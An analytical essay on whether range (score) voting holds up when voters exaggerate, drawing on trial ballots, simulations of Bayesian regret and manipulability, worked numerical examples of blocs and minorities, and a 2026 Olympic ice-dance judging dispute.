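*Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2016) compares laboratory participants with people who voted in 2012. The laboratory participants used the three scales in much the same way, but the voters' grading varied with the scale. The paper suggests this may be because negative grades only mean something when they concern real politicians. That seems plausible, since the laboratory participants had little reason to hesitate over giving a −1 to a point on a line.

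More surprisingly, some of the laboratory voters also behaved in ways that contradict strict rationality. Voters in a polling station could do this because they want to express an opinion, but laboratory participants have no obvious reason to express one about a point on a line. The researchers do not explain the laboratory behaviour. With only 21 voters, a middle score may sometimes be the best choice, as in the small committees described earlier, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been good votes.

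### What a vote that doesn't count can predict

A court had kept Nader off the ballot in Pennsylvania, so in her 2004 exit poll Quintal asked 656 voters whether they would have voted for him if he had been on it. Thirty-one (4.7 percent) said yes, compared with the roughly 0.5 percent who voted for him in states where they could. Smith and colleagues conclude that the respondents lied to exaggerate their support for him.

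Whether or not these people were lying, they were far less tactical when answering a pollster than real voters were in the booth, even under plurality, the system that advocates say forces people to be tactical. If hypothetical plurality votes understate strategy that much, hypothetical range votes probably understate it somewhat too. The 2016 survey has the same problem. The minor candidates Gary Johnson and Jill Stein did better in it than in the official count, and Igersheim and colleagues suggest that some of their supporters may have feared wasting a real vote.

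Trial voters also lack information. To exaggerate well, a voter needs some idea of who is in contention, and no polls show how other people will fill in an experimental ballot. François Allisson and Nicolas Brisset made a similar criticism of the 2012 experiment, arguing that the information available to voters limited what the researchers could conclude. The researchers defended their work in a reply, *Vote par approbation, vote par note* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2014).

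Trial votes also take place without campaigns. Smith and colleagues expect that after a real change to range voting, parties and the media would be "blaring for years" that giving a candidate less than 100 wastes a vote. The French researchers also expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method. *Honesty and Strategy in real-world voters* concedes this but predicts that even after a hundred years, a large fraction of voters would still score candidates with a good deal of honesty.

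That prediction could be right. Some voters in every one of these studies wanted to say what they think, and a campaign would not change that for all of them. But the advocates have no evidence about voters with long experience of range voting. Trial ballots are probably a fair guide to how people would fill in their first range ballot if no party had told them how, but they are unreliable for predicting how people would vote in their fifth close election. All the known biases of trial ballots lead them to overstate voters' honesty.

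### Ballots that counted

Some real elections use ballots that resemble scored ones. In Latvia, voters may cross out a candidate on their chosen party's list, leave the name alone or mark it with a plus, which amounts to a three-step scale. Voters in Germany and Luxembourg can give several points to the same candidate in some elections. These systems fill several seats at once, so they provide little evidence about contests for a single office. The votes closest to range voting with something at stake are those in Eppstein's polarised committees. He saw exaggeration become common there, but his account is a personal impression without figures.

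Critics of range voting also cite approval voting, which has a slightly longer record and creates similar incentives. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* argues that voters will learn to support only their favourite. FairVote, an American group that favours runoffs and instant-runoff voting, bases this argument on the "later-no-harm" criterion, which requires that supporting a second choice never hurt a voter's first. Approval and range voting both fail it. According to FairVote, voters who approve only their favourite will therefore gain an advantage over those who follow the instructions and approve everyone they find acceptable. It considers such methods suitable for surveys and some private elections, but not for elections where candidates campaign and voters care who wins.

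FairVote correctly says that approving a second candidate can defeat a voter's favourite, but it wrongly treats approving only one as the tactical choice in every case. As the algebra showed, a voter whose favourite can't win does better to approve a second choice.

The share of voters who approve only one candidate varies across studies. In the 2016 survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents approved only one candidate from a list of four, and about half approved only one from a list of nine. In the French experiments, the share never exceeded 25 percent. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the French are used to elections with several serious candidates, and because many Americans knew nothing about Johnson or Stein.

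A single approval can be both honest and strategic, as it would be for a Clinton supporter who disliked the other three candidates. To separate the two motives, Igersheim and colleagues looked for people who ignored the standard tactical advice, which was to approve whichever of Clinton and Trump they preferred and not the other. In the nine-candidate group, 19.4 percent ignored it, nearly all by approving neither. Two-thirds of these people approved exactly one other candidate, so they supported only one candidate, as FairVote predicts, but gave up any say between the two front-runners.

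The best evidence for FairVote's worry comes from another paid experiment, which Baujard, Igersheim and Laslier describe in their review. Forsythe, Rietz, Myerson and Weber (1996) put people in groups of 14. Six of them earned most if Blue won. The other eight earned least if Blue won, but four of these preferred Orange and four preferred Green:

| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
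| 4 | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| 4 | $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| 6 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.40 |

Under approval voting the eight could beat Blue easily by approving both Orange and Green. But each half had a reason to approve only its own favourite and hope that the other half would approve both. Blue won 19 percent of the approval elections without an opinion poll before the vote and 15 percent with one. If everyone approved their own favourite and Blue's supporters approved only Blue, Blue could win only when at least two of the four voters on each side did not approve the other side's favourite.

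People with money at stake do withhold second approvals, often enough that Blue, the candidate most of them like least, sometimes wins. But plurality elected Blue more often, 26 percent of the time without a poll and 20 percent with one. FairVote lists plurality among the methods worth considering for government elections but rejects the Borda count, which elected Blue least often, about 10 percent of the time.

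FairVote also claims that methods like approval voting have failed in every significant contested election that used them. Its examples include early elections of the US president and vice-president, and Bucklin voting, which several American cities tried in the early twentieth century. Neither closely resembles approval voting. In the early presidential elections, each elector had exactly two votes, and parties told their electors how to cast them. Under Bucklin voting, people ranked the candidates, and officials added second choices only if nobody had a majority of first choices.

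Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018 and St Louis, Missouri, did so in 2020, as Igersheim and colleagues note. FairVote is therefore out of date when it claims, on an undated page, that no government anywhere elects a single officeholder by anything other than plurality, runoffs or instant-runoff voting. Fargo's reform ended when North Dakota banned both approval voting and ranked-choice voting statewide in 2025. St Louis uses approval ballots for a first round that sends two candidates to a runoff, so voters have less reason to withhold approval from other candidates, since their favourite can advance by finishing second.

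In the St Louis mayoral primary of March 2021, the four candidates received approvals from about 57, 46, 39 and 14 percent of voters, an average of 1.56 approvals per voter. If nobody approved all four, which would have had no effect, then between 28 and 56 percent of voters approved more than one candidate, and the rest approved only one. The totals don't show how many of the rest did so tactically and how many liked only one candidate.

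## Whether approval voting is the worst case

Judging by the trial ballots, a real electorate would be a mix of candid and exaggerating voters. The lower-bound argument relies on the assumption that the result for such an electorate would fall between the results for an all-candid and an all-exaggerating one, but a single small election is enough to show that this isn't always true.

### Forty-five voters who exaggerate

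Suppose 55 voters honestly score A 10, B 7 and C 0, and 45 voters honestly score B 10, A 7 and C 0. A wins by 865 to 835 if everyone votes honestly, and by 550 to 450 if everyone exaggerates by giving their favourite 10 and the others 0. But if only the 45 exaggerate, B wins by 835 to 550.

Each of the 45 voters now scores A and B ten points apart, while each of the 55 scores them only three points apart. The smaller group gives its favorite a 450-point advantage and the larger group gives the other candidate 165, so the smaller group's favorite wins by 285 points.

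The trouble comes from one camp exaggerating more than the other. If the same fraction of each camp exaggerates, A always wins. But if the 55 are all candid, five exaggerators among the 45 are enough to elect B, by 835 to 830. If all 45 exaggerate, A wins only if at least 41 of the 55 do too.

Under any ranked rule that meets the majority criterion, the 45 can't change the result, however they vote, because A has 55 first places. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Condorcet methods meet the criterion, but the Borda count doesn't. Under the Borda count, A wins by 155 to 145 if everybody is honest, but B wins by 145 to 110 if the 45 put A last.

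### The same voters with approval ballots

The advocates' best reply is that approval voting has the same flaw. Honest voters in both camps approve A and B because they score both above their average for all the candidates, about 5.7.

| Who exaggerates | Range voting, A to B | Approval voting, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | **865** to 835 | 100 to 100 |
| Everybody | **550** to 450 | **55** to 45 |
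| Only the 55 | **865** to 450 | **100** to 45 |
| Only the 45 | 550 to **835** | 55 to **100** |

Approval voting also elects B when only the 45 exaggerate, and fewer of them need to do so. One exaggerator breaks the tie in B's favour, whereas B needs five under range voting. If all 45 exaggerate, 46 of the 55 have to retaliate under approval voting, compared with 41 under range voting.

So the bound holds here if the comparison is with approval voting under the same mixture of voters, but it fails if every approval voter is strategic, which is the comparison advocates usually make.

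It doesn't hold for every election, though. If the 55 honestly give B a 4 instead of a 7, and only the 45 exaggerate, range voting elects B by 670 to 550. On an approval ballot, the 55 don't approve B, because 4 is below their average of 4.7, and A wins by 55 to 45. The same happens for any honest score for B from 2 to 5. If the honest scores measure satisfaction, A is worth 865 points to the public and B only 670, so range voting does a good deal worse than approval voting with the same voters.

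The approval ballot protects these voters by making them exaggerate. They can't write 4, so they write 0, which gives A the full weight of their vote. On the longer scale they give A only six tenths of that weight, while their opponents still use all of theirs.

The opposite can happen too. Smith borrows an example from the mathematician Donald Saari in which 999 voters like A slightly better than B and detest C, while one voter has the reverse opinions. If everyone approves two candidates, B wins by 1,000 to 999. Smith says A would win under range voting if at least 1 percent of the voters were candid enough to score B at 0.9 instead of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, 1 percent is ten voters, which only produces a tie, and A needs eleven to win.

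Neither method, therefore, does at least as well as the other in every election. An advocate can still argue that range voting does better on average, but supporting that claim requires evidence from a great many elections.

### Measuring the damage

Simulations can supply them, and they usually grade voting methods by *Bayesian regret*. The calculation goes like this:

1. A computer invents some voters and candidates, and gives each voter a utility for each candidate.
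2. Each voter turns those utilities into a ballot by a fixed recipe, which may be honest or strategic.
3. The program counts the ballots and finds the winner.
4. It adds up everyone's utility for the winner and subtracts that from the total for the candidate with the highest total. The difference is the regret for that election.
5. It repeats all this many times and takes the average.

In the first election above, the regret is 30 points when only the 45 exaggerate, and zero in the other range elections. When the 55 give B a 4, the regret is 195 points.

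Smith compared 31 systems, counting each rule separately for honest and strategic voters. He used 144 combinations of electorate size, number of candidates and method of generating utilities, with at least 666,666 elections behind each figure. Some voters had random tastes, while others liked candidates who agreed with them on a few issues. Range voting had the least regret in all 144 combinations, whether voters were honest or strategic. Plurality had 3 to 10 times as much regret as range voting with honest voters and 2.3 to 3.0 times as much with strategic ones.

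These are the figures for five candidates and 20 voters with random tastes:

| Rule | Honest voters | Strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Borda count | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Approval voting | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Condorcet (Smith's version) | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Plurality | 0.49 | 0.92 |

Electing a candidate at random gives 1.50. Honest range voting has some regret because the voters normalise their scores.

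The Center for Election Science turns regret into a percentage called Voter Satisfaction Efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the method's regret to the regret of a random winner. Shentrup converts Smith's figures the same way in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*. Range voting scores 96.7 percent with honest voters and 79.0 percent with strategic ones. Approval voting scores 86.3 percent with honest voters and the same 79.0 percent when everyone exaggerates.

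The strategic column depends heavily on Smith's assumption that strategic voters act on opinion polls unrelated to what the voters think. The polls always put candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second. Under plurality, everybody then votes for whichever of those two she prefers, so the winner is the more popular of two candidates picked at random. Smith's figures confirm this, with a regret of 0.91522 for strategic plurality and 0.91523 for a rule that holds a majority vote between two random candidates.

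The ratio of 2.3 to 3.0 therefore compares voting rules when the polls are worthless. Range voting deserves some credit here, since a popular candidate who polls badly can still win if enough voters give both her and a front-runner the top score. But real front-runners are usually among the better-liked candidates, and then strategic plurality should do much less badly.

Later modellers changed this. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, poll the simulated voters, add some random error and let the voters respond to the result. The simulator described in *A Satisficing Voter Model* also uses polls, with strategies adapted from Quinn's earlier work. When every voter in it is strategic, Condorcet methods appear to be near optimal, as do approval and range voting. In Smith's table, Condorcet methods are almost as bad as plurality. The simulator's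 author warns that there may be mistakes in how the strategies were adapted, so this is only a hint that much of the gap in Smith's table came from his polls.

To model voters who misjudge the candidates, Smith also added random error to each voter's utilities before the vote. Range voting still came first, but with large errors all the serious methods finished within a factor of 1.3 of one another, compared with a factor of about ten when voters knew their own interests.

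### Simulations of mixed electorates

These figures don't cover mixtures of honest and strategic voters. The 55–45 election illustrates a worry that Smith's doubters also raised, that range voting might work well with either group alone but badly with both together, especially if one side had more strategic voters. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters*, a summary of the runs made in reply, accepts that this looks like a severe problem. It reports that range voting still had less regret than instant-runoff and Condorcet methods, even under conditions designed to make the problem severe, but it gives only the ranking and not the figures.

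That result matters for the choice between scores and rankings, but it doesn't test the lower-bound argument, which compares range voting with approval voting. The Center for Election Science's *Research Hub* goes further, putting range voting ahead of all its usual rivals for "any mixture" of honest and strategic voters. Even if that is true of average regret, it needn't be true of every election, as the example with 55 voters who give B a 4 shows.

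It also depends on whether "any mixture" means the same mixture under both rules. Comparing them that way assumes that changing the rule doesn't change how many people vote strategically. Smith points out that if voters were honest under a Condorcet method but strategic under range voting, the Condorcet method would have up to 30 percent less regret. He thinks voters would have to be deluded to behave that way.

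The Center's own simulations include a case called "one-sided strategy", in which the front-runner's supporters vote honestly and the runner-up's supporters don't. The 55–45 election is an example. The Center thinks this case is unlikely in practice because the front-runner's supporters would notice and retaliate. That is plausible when a campaign openly tells its voters to exaggerate, but less so when the imbalance comes from habit or temperament. Retaliation also has to be widespread to work, since B still wins the 55–45 election if 40 of the front-runner's 55 supporters retaliate.

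Wolk and her co-authors, two of whom helped to develop the satisfaction measure and campaign for a rival method, propose STAR voting instead. The two candidates with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff, where each ballot counts as one full vote for whichever of them it scores higher. In the 55–45 election, A and B reach the runoff no matter who exaggerates, and A wins it by 55 to 45.

Simulations from 2026 haven't settled the matter. In *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026), every voter is honest, so the results show each system at its best. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) simulates 100,000 three-candidate elections for each of several models of the electorate, and finds that instant-runoff voting rarely elects the weakest candidate. It did so most often when voters were extremely polarised. This helps defend a ranked rule against one criticism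 from range voting advocates, but it doesn't address the effect of mixing honest and strategic range voters.

### Measuring the opportunity

Green-Armytage instead measured how often the voters who prefer a losing candidate could together overturn an honest result. He counts such an election as manipulable. He used invented electorates and real ones assembled from American surveys between 1968 and 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100.

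| Manipulable elections, survey data | Three candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 3% | 22% |
| Plurality | 29% | 70% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 88% |
| Range voting | 59% | 93% |

Opportunities for strategic voting are also easy to use under range voting. The simplest strategy is to give the challenger the best possible score or rank and the current winner the worst. In the survey elections, this worked in nearly every range election where any strategy could. Under instant-runoff voting, far fewer elections were open to strategy, and this one worked in only 60 percent of them.

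Most opportunities for strategic voting under range voting come from lowering a rival's score. In one of Green-Armytage's simulated electorates, voters could change the winner by lowering a rival's score in 37 percent of three-candidate range elections, and by raising the challenger's score in 12 percent. Instant-runoff voting is immune to the tactic of lowering a rival, because ranking a rival lower has no effect until every candidate ranked above that rival has been eliminated.

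This test assumes that the challengers' supporters know exactly how everyone else has voted, that they all act together, and that nobody retaliates. The 55–45 election counts as manipulable, and so would an election in which the two candidates were almost equally good and the change of winner did the public almost no harm. Green-Armytage says that how often manipulation would happen and how it would affect social welfare are separate questions.

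### How both findings can be true

Manipulability measures how much opportunity voters have to gain by voting strategically. A voting method can offer many such opportunities and still score well on regret, which measures damage, if the manipulation does little harm.

Smith and Green-Armytage also differ in which voters they make strategic. When all of Smith's voters are strategic, the two camps largely offset each other, as they do when everyone exaggerates in the 55–45 election. Green-Armytage lets one camp vote strategically while its opponents stay honest. His test is closer to the mixture of honest and strategic voters that defeats the lower-bound argument, but he records only whether the winner could change, not how much anyone would lose.

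Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, put two measures side by side. They built 126,637 three-candidate elections from German surveys, and scored 54 rules on how often no group could change the result and on how often honest voting elected the candidate with the highest total satisfaction. A selection:

| Rule | No group can change the result | Honest votes elect the best candidate |
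|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Approval voting | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Range voting, normalised | 70.3% | 95.5% |
| Range voting, raw ratings | 18.1% | 100% |
| Random ballot | 100% | 51.8% |

Raw ratings score 100 percent by construction, because the researchers treated the ratings as the voters' utilities. Once voters normalise their ratings, honest range voting beats honest instant-runoff voting by one percentage point. Smith's ratios look far more dramatic, partly because he divides one small regret by another, and partly because random tastes produce many close elections, where the voting rule affects who wins. Among real politicians, one candidate is often clearly better liked, and most rules elect that candidate.

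The two columns can be combined. If honest range voting elects the best candidate in 95.5 percent of elections, and no group can change the result in 70.3 percent, then both must be true in at least 65.8 percent, since the exceptions add up to 34.2 percent. So even if one side took every opportunity and the other never responded, range voting would still elect the best candidate about two times in three. The corresponding guarantee is 67.3 percent for approval voting and 92.5 percent for instant-runoff voting. These are lower bounds, and actual results could be much better. But they are no evidence that approval voting is the worst case for range voting.

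If instant-runoff voters seldom gain by misreporting, many of them will probably be honest, while range voters have a standing reason to exaggerate. The fair comparison in Smith's figures would then be between honest instant-runoff voting and strategic range voting, which score 78.5 and 79.0 percent in Shentrup's conversion. Strategic range voting was slightly ahead in most of the three-candidate runs, but honest instant-runoff voting won a few by 4 to 6 percent. Range voting has a clear lead only if a fair number of its voters are honest and those who exaggerate are not concentrated on one side.

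### Choosing a number instead of a person

There is a proved limit on the harm that exaggeration can do in one setting. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study groups that average everyone's votes to choose a number between 0 and 1, which might be the share of a budget that goes to one of two uses. A French tax works much like this, because firms decide which schools and training programmes receive the money they owe. Firms may split the money as they like, but they typically give it all to one institution, especially if they are small.

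Suppose the average is heading for 0.5. If you want 0.6, you vote 1 to pull it up, while anyone who wants less than 0.5 votes 0. If the group is large and everyone reasons this way, the average settles at a number y such that the share of voters who want more than y equals y.

We can calculate how far y can be from the honest average. Let G(x) be the share of voters whose ideal is above x, so that G(y) = y. The honest average is the area under G between 0 and 1. Because G never rises as x increases, it is between y and 1 to the left of y, and at most y to the right. The area is therefore at least y² and at most y + (1 − y)y. If the honest average is 0.5, y must be between 0.29 and 0.71.

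This agrees with Renault and Trannoy's result that strategic voting moves an average of one half by at most about 0.2. They add that no average can move by more than 0.21, but a simple case contradicts that. If half the voters want 0.5 and the other half want 0, the honest average is 0.25. When they vote strategically, the first half vote 1 and the second half vote 0, so the outcome is 0.5. This shift of 0.25 is the most that the limits above allow.

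Even here, the outcome with a mixed electorate can fall outside the range between the all-honest and all-strategic outcomes. If 55 percent of voters want 0.7 and 45 percent want 0.3, the result is 0.52 when everyone votes honestly and 0.55 when everyone votes strategically. If only the second group is strategic, it votes 0 and the result is 0.385. Renault and Trannoy cite a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which the outcome fell between the honest and strategic predictions, but the rule does not guarantee this.

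These limits don't carry over to electing a person. A voter who wants a budget share of 0.6 tries to raise the average only until it reaches 0.6, and tries to lower it if it goes higher. A voter who wants A to win never has a reason to lower A's score. The candidate with the highest average wins, so a small shift can change the result. In the 55–45 election, the honest averages are 8.65 for A and 8.35 for B, so B wins if the gap shifts by more than 0.3 in B's favor.

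## Organised groups, single issues and extreme scores

The 45 voters who beat 55 by exaggerating were nearly half the electorate, but critics of range voting also worry about much smaller groups, such as a single-issue campaign that tells its members to give one candidate the top score and everyone else the bottom. They argue that the totals would then show which group was best organised, not how strongly the public felt. Advocates reply that a small group with strong feelings sometimes ought to win.

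### The case for the intense minority

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the classic statement of that claim in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares much more about the result than the majority does. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, quote his remark that such a case may be the nearest modern equivalent of what James Madison, a chief drafter of the US Constitution, meant by tyranny.

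*The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting*, an advocates' page, gives a more everyday example of three people sharing a pizza. Two like pepperoni best but think mushroom is almost as good, and the third is Jewish and can't eat pepperoni. If the two give pepperoni 10 and mushroom 9, and the third gives them 0 and 10, mushroom wins by 28 to 20. Few people would insist on pepperoni just because the majority prefers it.

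Balinski and Laraki (2015) report in *Majority Measures* that Dahl wanted a rule that would let a minority block a majority only when the majority was relatively apathetic and the minority relatively intense. They complain in the later paper that he never says how large the minority must be.

The sizes of the groups matter a great deal. Suppose 100 voters grade two candidates 0, 1 or 2. Thirty-three give A a 2 and B a 1, 33 give A a 1 and B a 0, and 34 give A a 0 and B a 2. Although 66 voters prefer A, B has more 2s and fewer 0s, and wins by 101 points to 99. If the groups number 35, 35 and 30, A has more 2s and fewer 0s, and wins by 105 to 95. Range voting supplies the figure that Dahl left out, because one voter with a ten-point preference balances ten voters with a one-point preference the other way.

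Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the intensity problem, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book. He thought that minorities in the United States owed their protection mainly to values that most citizens share.

### Identical ballots from different voters

The two pepperoni lovers know why their friend won't eat it, but election officials know nothing about a voter who gives B 10 and A 0. She may be unable to bear A, or she may think A deserves a 7 and have written 0 because a campaign told her to.

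Suppose 76 voters honestly score A 10 and B 7, and the other 24 all score B 10 and A 0. B wins by 772 points to 760. If the 24 scored honestly, B is the better choice for the public by 12 points. If they actually value A at 7, A would give the public 928 points of satisfaction and B only 772, so electing B loses 156 points. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no counting method can distinguish them.

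The economist Nicolaus Tideman raised a related complaint in an email to advocates. He accepted that both sides would probably use about the same amount of strategy, but he disliked the pretence that people are supposed to vote sincerely when those who understand the system have no qualms about voting strategically. Lomax, in *Tideman Criticism of Range Voting*, replies that there is no pretence, because nobody tells voters how to space their scores. A voter chooses how far to magnify her preferences, and she will magnify them when the result matters to her. Lomax thinks nobody else has the right to call that insincere.

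This makes the scores accurate by definition, so they are no longer evidence of anything else. People with strong feelings usually show them by doing something that takes time or money, such as canvassing or giving to a campaign. Writing 0 takes no more effort than writing 7, so a voter who hardly cares can do it too. Lomax also says he would think less of a candidate who refused to admit that an opponent might be a good choice, an attitude that could discourage candidates from asking for extreme scores. But a pressure group isn't standing for office, so it can send its members a list of 10s and 0s without losing votes.

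### How large the bloc must be

Suppose m voters each score A above B by g points, and a bloc of n voters gives B the full scale of S points more than A. A's supporters put A ahead by m × g points, and the bloc puts B ahead by n × S, so B wins when

n / m > g / S

If the majority scores A three points above B on a ten-point scale, the bloc needs more than three-tenths as many voters as the majority to elect B. In an electorate of 100, that means 24 voters, because 24 × 10 is 240 and 76 × 3 is 228. With 23 voters, the bloc would lose by one point. The bloc needs 10 voters if the majority's gap is one point, 34 if it is five points, and 45 if it is eight.

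On a longer scale, voters can express smaller differences, but a smaller bloc can also outvote a majority. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, gives an extreme case on a scale of 0 to 100. Ninety-eight voters score A one point above B, and one voter gives A 0 and B 100. B wins by two points, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. On a whole-number scale of 0 to 10, one voter can outvote at most nine with the opposite preference.

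Richard Darlington, who favours a Condorcet method, presents this as a race between two candidates, in which the 98 voters who prefer A would have to give up 99 percent of their influence. Their scores would be more plausible if there were a third candidate, C, whom everybody detested, because they could then honestly give A 100, B 99 and C 0. If the one voter who prefers B gives B 100 and both A and C 0, B beats A by 9,802 to 9,800.

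He also tried to build a realistic case, with 999 imaginary voters spread along a left–right line in a bell curve. A stood at the exact centre and B a little to the right, and each voter's score for a candidate fell with the distance between them. A was closer to 551 voters and B to 448. Darlington then had the voters furthest to the right switch, one at a time, to giving B the highest score anyone had given and A the lowest. B won after nine had switched. In a smaller version in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (Darlington, 2017), A leads by 59 voters to 40, and five exaggerators reverse the result.

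So few exaggerators are needed because A and B are only 0.257 apart on the line. No honest voter's scores for them differ by more than that, while an exaggerator can score them about 3.35 apart. A leads by about 26 points in the honest totals, and each voter who switches to exaggerating cuts that lead by about 3.1.

Darlington calls a result like 551 to 448 a landslide, and by majority rule it is. But A's lead in total satisfaction is only 0.026 per voter, under 1 percent of the range of scores, so electing B would leave the public almost as satisfied. The example is therefore a stronger objection to range voting for someone who already believes in majority rule. It also assumes that voters don't stretch their scores to the full range. If they did, A would win by the same 551 to 448, since there are only two candidates.

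### Whether the majority can protect itself

Advocates point out that no majority has to put up with any of this. *The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting* uses a scale of 0 to 99 and this example:

| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 99 | 10 |

Y wins by 7,401 to 5,049, although X is the favourite of 51 of the 100 voters. But if all 51 give X 99 and every other candidate 0, the other 49 can't stop X from winning. The Center for Election Science therefore says in *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* that score voting never prevents a majority from getting its way. It adds that if a majority doesn't bother to vote this way, its members must be almost indifferent.

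How much bother it takes depends on the size of the bloc. Suppose again that the majority's honest gap is three points out of ten. The table gives the number of its members who must use the full scale to keep A in front:

| Bloc for B | Majority for A | Members of the majority who must use the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 76 | 2 |
| 30 | 70 | 13 |
| 40 | 60 | 32 |
| 45 | 55 | 41 |
| 49 | 51 | 49 |

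Small blocs are easy to stop, and a majority might do it without trying. If one in five majority voters uses the full scale out of habit, a bloc needs 31 voters in 100 to win, instead of 24. Only a campaign almost as disciplined as the bloc's own can stop a bloc of 45 or more. So the reply works best against the tiny groups in the critics' most dramatic examples, and worst against a large, disciplined party facing a slightly larger but less disciplined one.

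Darlington gives another reason to think that majorities would learn to exaggerate their scores. Newspapers would report that B had won although more voters had scored A above B than the reverse. A's supporters would suspect the other side of exaggerating, and would exaggerate themselves next time. Contests between two candidates would soon amount to ordinary majority rule, and voters would be more cynical. Advocates argue more optimistically in *Criticisms of Range Voting* that a one-sided advantage would correct itself over time.

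But a majority that can always protect itself from a fake minority can also override a real one. If the two pepperoni lovers give mushroom a 0, they get pepperoni whatever the third person does. Advocates who use this reply can still say that range voting lets a majority be generous, but not that it protects minorities from an ungenerous majority.

The other common reply is that an outvoted majority loses little, since its members said they didn't mind much. Lomax argues that A's supporters will lose this way only if most of them can live with B. But on a normalised ballot, a three-point gap is small only compared with the gap between the best candidate and the worst. Suppose B would close the local hospital and C would end elections altogether. A voter might honestly give A 10, B 7 and C 0, although losing the hospital would be a disaster for her. If C dropped out, voters like her would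 give B a 0, and the bloc behind B would need 51 voters in 100 to win instead of 24. An organised group therefore has most to gain when a candidate whom voters fear more is also on the ballot.

### Extreme candidates

By the same formula, a bloc needs many more voters when its own candidate is the one other voters fear. If most voters would honestly score A nine points above B, a bloc backing B needs 48 voters in 100. Low scores like these appeared in the French trials, where voters who didn't approve of Le Pen mostly gave her the lowest grade.

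A 2012 French poll of 737 people, reprinted by Balinski and Laraki, shows how much this lowers a candidate's average. People graded each candidate on a seven-step verbal scale. If the top grade is worth 6 points and the bottom grade, "To Reject", is worth 0, the averages are 3.00 for François Hollande, 2.79 for the centrist François Bayrou, 2.48 for Nicolas Sarkozy and 1.73 for Le Pen, whom 48 percent rejected. If everyone who graded Le Pen "Good" or better had given her the top grade, her average would have risen only to 2.27. For her to win, her supporters would also have had to lower the other candidates' averages. In the official first round, where people could vote for only one candidate, she received nearly twice as many votes as Bayrou.

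So the objection is a stronger warning about organised groups than about extremists. A bloc can decide which of several tolerable candidates wins, but it can hardly elect someone most people detest.

### Organised groups under other rules

Single-issue groups do well under ordinary voting too. Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies* uses an argument by Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt. In it, three groups each make up a fifth of the electorate, and each cares only about one issue, on which the other 80 percent of voters disagree with it. A party that promises all three groups what they want wins 60 to 40.

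Honest scores could stop such a coalition. Suppose each promise is worth 3 points to the group that wants it and costs everybody else 1. A member of any of the three groups gains 3 and loses 2, so the party is worth one point more to her than its opponent. Each of the remaining 40 voters loses 3. If voters score the parties honestly, the coalition's party loses by 120 points to 60. But if the 60 members exaggerate, their party wins. If everyone exaggerates, it still wins by 600 to 400, the same result as under majority rule.

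Low turnout also helps organised groups, as it does in party primaries. Suppose that, of 1,000 registered voters, 90 belong to a group that always votes, and 30 percent of the other 910 turn out, or 273 people. In a plurality primary, the 90 can win if the 273 split evenly among four or more candidates. Under range voting, such a split doesn't matter, but the group's higher turnout multiplies the effect of its extreme scores. If the 273 each score A three points above B, they put A ahead by 819. If the 90 each score B ten points above A, they put B ahead by 900. So 9 percent of the registered voters elect B, who would lose a straight majority vote by 273 to 90.

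The Center for Election Science says instant-runoff voting can thwart a majority without any plot. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, voters preferred Andy Montroll to the winner, Bob Kiss, by 54 percent to 46. The Center also gives an example, as contrived as Darlington's, in which more than a million people vote and the instant-runoff winner is the first choice of only two, while everybody else prefers candidate A to the winner. That example requires a long list of candidates and a very particular pattern of rankings, while Darlington's requires only two candidates and one stubborn voter. Instant-runoff voting always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, so it would elect the majority's favourite in Darlington's example.

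### Judges, reviewers and trimmed averages

Extreme scores have often been a problem outside elections too. At the 2026 Winter Olympics, the French judge in the ice dance free dance scored the French couple nearly eight points above the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates. The International Skating Union (ISU)'s official result sheet, *Ice Dance*, puts the French ahead in that part of the event by 135.64 to 134.67. According to Newsday (2026), the Americans would have won gold without the French judge's scores. The ISU said it had full confidence in the marks. Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) reported that nearly 17,000 people had signed a petition for an investigation.

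This was one judge, and nothing in these reports shows that she coordinated with anyone or marked dishonestly. She may have thought the French skated much better. Her marks would look the same either way, as would a voter's scores on a ballot. But the skating union knows who its judges are and can question them.

Figure skating uses the usual countermeasure to extreme scores, a trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest marks. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, dispute the common belief that trimming prevents strategic misreporting. A judge can still raise the result by exaggerating. Suppose nine judges give 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and one of those who gave 8 changes it to 10. Officials discard the 10, but they now keep a 9 that they would otherwise have discarded. The trimmed average rises from 8.00 to 8.14, compared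 with a rise to 8.22 without trimming.

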